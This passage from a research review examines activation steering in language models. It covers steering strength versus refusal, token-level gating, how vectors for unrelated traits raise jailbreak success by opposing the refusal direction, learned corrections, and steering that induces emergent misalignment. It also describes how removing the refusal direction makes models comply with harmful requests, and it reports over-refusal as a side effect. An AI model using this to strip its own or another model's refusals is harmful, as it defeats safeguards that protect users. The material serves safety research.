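where $B_0$ is the value without steering. (The theorem in the paper omits the factor of one half, but its proof includes it.) With $\Delta\lambda = 1$, a strength of 2.2 multiplies the odds by about nine. The model that refused 10% of harmful requests would then refuse at least half of them, and at a strength of 4.4 at least 90%.

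The curve is S-shaped and nearly straight only in the middle, although Wolf and colleagues summarise it as a linear gain. Its slope at the start is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda(1-B_0^2)$, which is about 90 times smaller for a model that refuses one harmful request in a thousand than for one that refuses one in ten. Weak steering therefore has much less effect on models that rarely refuse harmful requests, which need it most.

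For helpfulness, they consider questions with a correct answer. Suppose a question has two wrong answers with equal weight, say 1 each, and steering raises the score of one and lowers that of the other by the same amount. With a change of 0.1, the weights become 1.105 and 0.905, a total of 2.01. With a change of 1, they become 2.72 and 0.37, a total of 3.09. Small changes nearly cancel out, but larger ones add weight to the wrong answers overall, roughly in proportion to the square of the change. If $P_0$ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, the resulting bound is

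$$P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + c\,(1-P_0)\big(1+\tfrac{1}{2}k^2\alpha^2\big)} .$$

Here *k* measures how much noise each unit of steering strength adds to the scores. The constant *c* measures how tight the bound is, and was at most 0.5 in the reported results. The bound holds with probability $1-2/T$, where *T* is the number of likely answers, so it is only one half for a question with four choices.

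Wolf and colleagues conclude from the two formulas that weak steering is efficient, because alignment rises linearly while helpfulness falls only quadratically. The experiments may support this conclusion, but the second formula can't, because it only sets an upper limit on helpfulness. It shows that a strong vector must reduce helpfulness, but it doesn't rule out a large reduction from a weak one. The limit is also loose. With $P_0 = 0.9$, *c* = 0.45 and *k* = 0.5, it allows a probability of 0.92 at a strength of 2.5, which is higher than without steering.

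To check the theory, they steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. The vectors were principal directions from 128 pairs. They measured alignment on 100 requests or statements, and helpfulness on multiple-choice MMLU questions in subjects such as international law and medical genetics. They ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

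On Llama 2, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of *B* in every case, with a moderate loss of helpfulness. Helpfulness was highest near zero strength and fell slowly at first, then faster, until the model was close to guessing. Scores on programming tasks also peaked near zero. For the models and behaviours tested, steering within a certain range of strengths changed the behaviour a lot but MMLU performance only a little.

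The match with the formulas is less impressive. The alignment curves fit the data with values of $\Delta\lambda$ between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurements of the hidden states gave only 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to measuring over too wide a range of strengths. In the test with harmful requests, the model always chose its most likely next token, so its response to each request flipped at a particular strength. The smooth average curve reflects how those strengths are spread over 100 requests, and many different theories would predict a similar curve.

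They also derive a guarantee that a strong enough vector will make the model give an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt, provided that the vector separates safe from unsafe answers for that prompt and the change in the final state keeps growing in proportion to the vector's strength. They observed this proportional growth only at low strengths. InferAligner's results with adversarial prompts are therefore better evidence of robustness than the guarantee.

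### Steering only when the text calls for it

If steering always has side effects, it makes sense to steer only when necessary. InferAligner checks whether to steer once per request, whereas methods such as DSAS check at every token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) also checks at every token, and tests the result in longer conversations and on larger models than most earlier work. It steers towards honesty and compassion and leaves refusal to future work, so its results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

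They built each vector from 50 scenarios in which the model itself wrote a good and a bad answer under opposite system prompts. A logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, gave both a direction *v* of length 1 and a threshold *m* along it. If a token's hidden state *h* extends $\rho$ along *v*, they compare three ways of steering:

- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
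- Target steering moves each token below the threshold to a fixed value *s*, so that $h' = h + (s-\rho)\,v$.
- Mirror steering moves tokens below the threshold by an amount that depends on their distance from it, so that $h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,v$.

With a threshold of 2 and a strength of 1, mirror steering moves a token from 1 to 3 and another from −1 to 5. A token at 2.5 does not move. Herbster and colleagues used strengths of 3 or 4, which push tokens well beyond their mirror image.

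The test gave the models a malicious system prompt that told them to conceal a mistake or to dismiss a distressed user. Another language model scored the answers for the desired trait and for coherence, both out of 100. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with the accuracy on MMLU for each vector:

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
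| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82% | 81 | 94 | 82% |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Uniform steering | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Target steering | 77 | 87 | 66% | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 79% | 71 | 95 | 82% |

All three methods restored much of the desired behaviour. Mirror steering preserved the model's knowledge best but was the least effective for honesty. On a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, results for compassion were similar, but uniform steering did clearly better for honesty, scoring 80 compared with 66 for target steering and 54 for mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues chose the layers and strengths using these same scores, so the figures probably overstate the methods' performance a little.

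The 16-point loss on MMLU with target steering shows how a gate can fail. On Llama, much ordinary text falls near or below the honesty threshold, so the method keeps correcting text that isn't dishonest. The threshold is set between honest and dishonest answers, and exam questions can fall on either side of it. Gates for refusal carry the same risk, since a threshold between two sets of requests may put an unrelated harmless request on the wrong side.

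Steering only the tokens that the model writes was much weaker, with honesty reaching only 38 to 42 on Llama. This fits the set-up, since the malicious instruction is in the prompt and continues to influence the answer unless steering also changes the instruction's hidden states.

The effects of all three methods lasted over multi-turn conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about concealed mistakes and 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, which tested compassion. A second copy of the model was the other speaker in both sets. Uniform steering led to the most repetition. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. Mirror steering added little repetition. Testing only single replies would have missed much of this difference.

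The honesty vector also worked in situations unlike those it was derived from. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, target steering raised Llama's honesty score from 54% to 81%, and mirror steering raised it to 76%. In a text version of the game Among Us, where two impostors have to deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty reduced their win rate from 51% to 5% with target steering and to 20% with mirror steering.

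In the result most relevant to safety, Herbster and colleagues tested a copy of Llama that they had fine-tuned on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. The original model's honesty vector raised the copy's honesty score from 46% to at least 75%, above the original's 56%. As with InferAligner, a vector from one model worked on a related model with different weights. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 41% to between 21% and 24%. An honesty vector apparently leaves much other misbehavior uncorrected, so a developer who also wants refusals would need another vector.

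Checking every token took no measurable extra time. Llama needed about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering when it processed one request at a time.

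## What else changes in the model when a vector is added?

Adding a vector for one trait can change unrelated behaviour, including how often the model complies with harmful requests. In one audit, vectors unrelated to refusal raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. A learned correction can remove most of the increase, but each vector needs its own correction. Nearly all of this evidence comes from vectors added at selected layers, so extending it to in-context vectors is an inference.

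Users would probably notice the broken text that Brumley and colleagues found, and an exam would reveal the loss of helpfulness that Wolf and colleagues measured. Weakened refusal is harder to spot, because the model can still write fluently and answer ordinary questions well.

### Vectors for unrelated traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They deliberately chose traits with no explicit link to refusal, including self-awareness, openness, opposition to LGBTQ rights and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user). They built a mean-difference vector for each trait from multiple-choice questions.

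They then gave each steered model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard safety test, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Each request came in a plain form and two adversarial forms. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points on plain requests, but some vectors raised it by more than 30 points on adversarial prompts. Li and colleagues open their paper with a case in which a self-awareness vector alone raises Qwen 14B's attack success rate from 4% to 42%. This looks like an outlier, since the average change for plain requests on that model was 3.3 points across all vectors and strengths.

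A trait's name did not reliably predict its vector's effect. The sycophancy and openness vectors generally made models comply more, as one might expect. But a vector for coordinating with AI systems, which sounds risky, made them comply less, and so did the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights. On the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply raised the false refusal rate, while the self-awareness vector lowered it. A vector that seems to make a model safer may therefore just make it refuse more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

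### The refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain these changes with the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that this single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, researchers compute the difference in hidden states between harmful and harmless requests at each layer, test how well each candidate controls refusal on separate requests, and keep the best one. Adding this direction to the hidden states can make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

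A vector for another trait can point partly along this direction or against it. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first number is at least 2. After a harmful request, the state is (4, 1). Three vectors of the same length, all of which strongly increase the second number, have different effects on refusal:

| Vector | Cosine with the refusal direction | New state | Does the model refuse? |
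|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | (7, 5) | Yes |
| (0, 5) | 0 | (4, 6) | Yes |
| (−3, 4) | −0.6 | (1, 5) | No |

If an adversarial prompt had already lowered the state to (2.5, 1), adding a fifth of the last vector would be enough to stop the refusal. This could be why steering does more harm when combined with adversarial prompts.

Cosines between real vectors are usually much smaller. But even a cosine of 0.1 is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016.

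To test the explanation, Li and colleagues calculated how fast each vector changes the attack success rate (ASR),

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(1.5)-\mathrm{ASR}(-1.5)}{3},$$

and fitted a straight line to the slopes and cosines for each model. In five of the six models, the line accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors (an *R*² of 0.85 to 0.91). The more a vector pointed against refusal, the more it raised the attack success rate. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, *R*² was only 0.02.

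The fit is less reliable than these values make it look, because it covers only the adversarial form that showed the clearest effect and uses about nine vectors per model, judging by the reported p-values.

The line was also steeper in larger models. Each 0.1 decrease in cosine added about 4 points per unit of strength on Llama 2 7B and 19 on Qwen 32B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. However, cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length, and at the same cosine a longer vector moves the state further along the refusal direction. A model with longer vectors would therefore have a steeper line even if its refusals were no more fragile.

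A correlation can't show that the overlap causes the harm, so Li and colleagues also removed it. If *r* is the refusal direction with length 1, the cleaned vector is

$$v_\perp = v - (r^{\top}v)\,r .$$

In the example, (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), so adding it no longer changes the first number. On the real models, the same step reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%, and by 11% on Qwen 3B.

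The overlap predicts the harm well, so it is odd that removing it helps so little. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, not only *r*, and that later layers may restore the part they removed. If refusal does depend on several directions, the cosine may predict the harm mainly because a vector that opposes one of them probably opposes the others too.

### A learned correction

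Instead of assuming which direction does the harm, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used an optimiser to find it. Both also worked on the audit. They call the method Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering. (Its acronym, CAST, is also the name of the unrelated gating method that Fereidouni and colleagues tested.) It subtracts the vector's component along a learned direction *r* and then stretches the result to the original length:

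$$\tilde v = v - (r^{\top}v)\,r, \qquad v^{*} = \tilde v\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert \tilde v\rVert}.$$

The optimiser starts from a random *r* and adjusts it so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. To measure refusal, Li and Kasneci use the probabilities of a small set *R* of tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", in the first four tokens of a reply:

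$$D_R = \sum_{s\in R} p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where *p* is the probability without steering and *q* the probability with it. $D_R$ is positive if steering makes these tokens less likely and negative if it makes them more likely. The optimiser can therefore keep improving its score by making the model refuse more than it did originally. Two limits restrain it:

- On prompts about the target trait, the model's probabilities must stay close to those under the original vector.
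- On harmless requests, refusal must not become more likely than it is without steering.

The complete objective is

$$L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda_e\,(L_{\text{effect}}-\varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f\,(L_{\text{false}}-\varepsilon_f),$$

where the three losses measure lost refusals, lost effect on the trait and added false refusals. The tolerances $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_f$ set the limits, with $\varepsilon_f = 0$. The weights $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_f$ rise while the model exceeds the corresponding limit and fall once it is within it, so nobody has to balance the three aims by hand. Training used 1,844 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, and 800 or 900 prompts about the trait. It took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for the two smaller models and two hours for the largest.

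Li and Kasneci tested vectors for willingness to accept correction, power-seeking and self-awareness. They used plain harmful requests and six kinds of adversarial prompt, three of which were not used in training. The table gives attack success rates at a strength of 1. The mean covers all combinations of trait and prompt type, and the worst case is the highest rate for any combination.

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B, mean | Worst | Qwen 2.5 14B, mean | Worst | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Worst |
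|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

The learned correction worked much better than removing the refusal direction, which left Llama's worst case unchanged. On both Qwen models, the learned correction brought the mean below the unsteered model's.

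Subtracting a component from a vector can make a model safer than it was with no vector at all. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Removing the harmful vector's component along (−0.8, 0.6), instead of along the refusal direction, changes it from (−3, 4) to (0.84, 1.12), which becomes (3, 4) when rescaled to the original length. The push towards the trait is still 4, but the push of 3 against refusal has become a push of 3 towards it. The corrected vectors for the Qwen models are probably partly refusal vectors for a similar reason.

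The limits seem to prevent most of the increase in refusals that this might suggest. On 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, corrected vectors raised the false refusal rate by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered rate. Li and Kasneci dropped the limits one at a time for one vector on Llama. Without the limit on false refusals, the false refusal rate rose by 13.2 points. Without either limit, it rose by 50.4 points, although the attack success rate was only about two points lower than with both.

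The corrected vectors also kept most of their intended effect. On average, their effect on the target behaviour was 105% of the original vectors' effect on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B. But they didn't remove all the side effects. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was 81.9% without a vector, and it fell by 3 to 7 percentage points with the original vectors and by 4 to 7 with the corrected ones.

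Li and Kasneci report that attack success stayed within five points of the unsteered rate at every strength they tested, but this figure is an average over the three traits. On Llama, the vector for accepting correction, applied at a strength of 1.5, still raised the success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt by 12.5 points. The uncorrected version of this vector raised it by 47.2 points, so the improvement is large, but a developer who relied on the average would underestimate the remaining risk.

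A correction for one vector also transfers poorly to another. The cosines between the directions learned for the three traits ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector on Qwen 7B. This reduced the vector's increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas removing a direction learned for sycophancy brought the rate 5.5 points below that of the unsteered model. A developer would therefore have to train a correction for each vector, which makes the method much less appealing, since it otherwise needs only a few examples and no training.

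### Bias, honesty and other behaviour

Steering can change behaviors other than refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in *SteeringSafety*, using 18 datasets in nine areas. They steered the models to reduce social bias, to reduce hallucination (unsupported claims or claims that contradict the given text), or to suppress refusal, and measured the effects in all the other areas.

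They score the intended effect as the share of the remaining gap to a perfect result that steering closes. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 closes half the gap and scores 0.5. For the side effects, which they call entanglement, they use

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset *d* and *n* the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring makes large changes count more. If one of nine datasets changes by 30 points and the others don't change, entanglement is 10 points, although the average change is only 3.3. Improvements count as much as losses, so a high value means that a vector is unselective, which is not always harmful.

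Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below two points in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgement. In these areas, entanglement exceeded 10 points on Llama and reached about 5 on the other two models. Exam-style tests alone would have missed most of these changes.

The direction of the changes was hard to predict. Vectors against hallucination shifted political answers up to 28 points left in one model and up to 25 points right in another. One of these vectors also made Llama more biased and partly compliant with harmful requests. Suppressing refusal lowered scores for everyday moral judgement by up to 26 points, with severe losses on Llama but almost none on Qwen.

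Siu and colleagues also tested two ways to limit side effects. The first discards any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they targeted refusal or hallucination. The second is a gate that steers only when a prompt resembles a set of examples. For refusal and hallucination, the gate had fewer side effects than unfiltered steering, and its intended effect was similar or stronger. It worked badly for bias because questions about bias looked too much like ordinary instructions.

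The benchmark doesn't include vectors that make a model refuse more. Siu and colleagues left them out because earlier work had found that such vectors make models refuse everything, and because their unsteered models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Their results are therefore little guide to the side effects of a gated refusal vector like InferAligner's.

### Comparison with a prompt

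Any method of changing a model's behaviour can have side effects, so it matters whether steering has more than a prompt with the same aim. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. (A different group studied task vectors in small models.) As in *AxBench*, the model had to work one of 500 concepts into its answers. Yang and colleagues built each vector from 72 contrast pairs.

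Eleven of the 15 measures record side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, following instructions, bias, truthfulness, attack success and false refusal. For each, the side effect is the score without steering minus the score with it. The 11 differences were scaled to a common range and averaged.

On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a tailored prompt also had a larger average side effect. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. The average gives attack success no more weight than an exam score, so two methods with the same average could differ considerably in safety.

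The next table shows some of the results for the 2B model, all on scales from 0 to 2. PSR is a trained vector with a gate that sets the strength for each token. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss in relevance, English | Other languages | Loss in fluency, English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
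| Mean difference, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The mean-difference vector had a third of the prompt's effect on the concept and did more damage. When users wrote in a language other than English, the damage more than doubled, while the effect on the concept stayed about the same. A developer who tests a vector only in English could therefore greatly underestimate the disruption for other users.

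Applying PSR at all layers instead of one had a stronger effect and damaged fluency much less. This is encouraging for in-context vectors, which also act at every layer, but they lack PSR's training and gate.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses. At least some side effects therefore depend on the vector's direction, because a general disturbance would do similar damage both ways. The audit by Li and colleagues also found this dependence for refusal.

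### Misalignment from a narrow source

The copy of Llama that Herbster and colleagues trained on risky financial data also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and training on code with security holes can also cause it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vector can transfer the problem to a model that hasn't had that training.

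They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code. They then ran 6,000 programming requests, without answers, through the copy and the original, and averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states at each layer. They added this difference to the original model at selected layers, for every prompt token and the first few answer tokens.

The main measure was the share of harmful requests that received an answer both harmful and coherent. These are the results on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests:

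| Model | Original | Trained on insecure code | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In every model, the vector had a larger effect than the training it came from. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be the more serious risk. But they added three times the average shift at each steered layer, which pushed the model much further in this direction than the training had. At a strength of 1, the share for Qwen 3.5 27B was only 0.3%.

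The share for that model peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5. It fell to zero at 5 because only 4 of the model's 313 answers were still coherent enough to count, not because the model had become safe again. The exact values also depend on the set-up, since Cao and colleagues report both 12.8% and 23.3% for this model at a strength of 3.

Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the size of the disturbance and the subject of programming don't fully explain the result. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made the model more harmful.

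Cao and colleagues test their vector on harmful requests, so their results mainly show that a vector from a narrow source can weaken refusal in general. "Misalignment" is a broad word for this. Emergent misalignment originally meant bad behaviour in response to open questions, and Cao and colleagues note that models with it can still refuse harmful requests. Their vector also comes from two models processing the same text, whereas an example-derived vector comes from one model processing two different texts. The closest example-derived equivalent would be a vector from pairs of insecure and secure programs.

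### Do the findings apply to in-context vectors?

These studies mostly use mean differences at one layer or a few selected layers, whereas in-context vectors use the principal direction and act at every layer and every token. No one appears to have published measurements of how an in-context vector for politeness, or the detoxification and style vectors in the earlier sections, affect attack success, so the claim that they could weaken refusal is an inference.

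The closest evidence on style comes from a vector that shortens answers. When Li and Kasneci added it to Qwen 7B, the mean attack success rate rose from 24.5% to 32.5%. The change ranged from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 26, depending on the kind of adversarial prompt. Their correction reduced the mean to 12.2% and kept the answers just as short. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested two other vectors with harmless aims on 400 harmful requests. One made models answer in JSON, a data format, and the other made them more willing to answer ordinary questions. All the steered models became more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Since vectors for brevity and data formats can have this effect, vectors for formality or cheerfulness might too.

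For detoxification, the closest result comes from Yi and colleagues. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their vectors barely changed the share of exchanges that Llama Guard flagged. But the researchers didn't use adversarial prompts, which caused most of the harm in the other studies.

Of the methods Siu and colleagues tested, LAT is the most similar to an in-context vector. It takes the principal direction of differences between randomly paired examples and adds it at several layers and every token. Even when they used it to suppress refusal, it had little success, and it increased refusal on two of the three models. This is mildly reassuring, although their filter excluded the settings that disturb the model most.

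It is hard to predict whether a politeness vector would make a model refuse more or less often. Refusals are usually courteous and apologetic, so the vector might point towards refusal and cause more false refusals. But agreeable text is also polite, and sycophancy vectors pointed away from refusal. The vector might weaken refusal even without overlapping with the refusal direction, since Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors did so. A developer could test this directly by giving the model harmful and harmless requests, in plain and adversarial forms, with and without the vector at the strength they intend to use.
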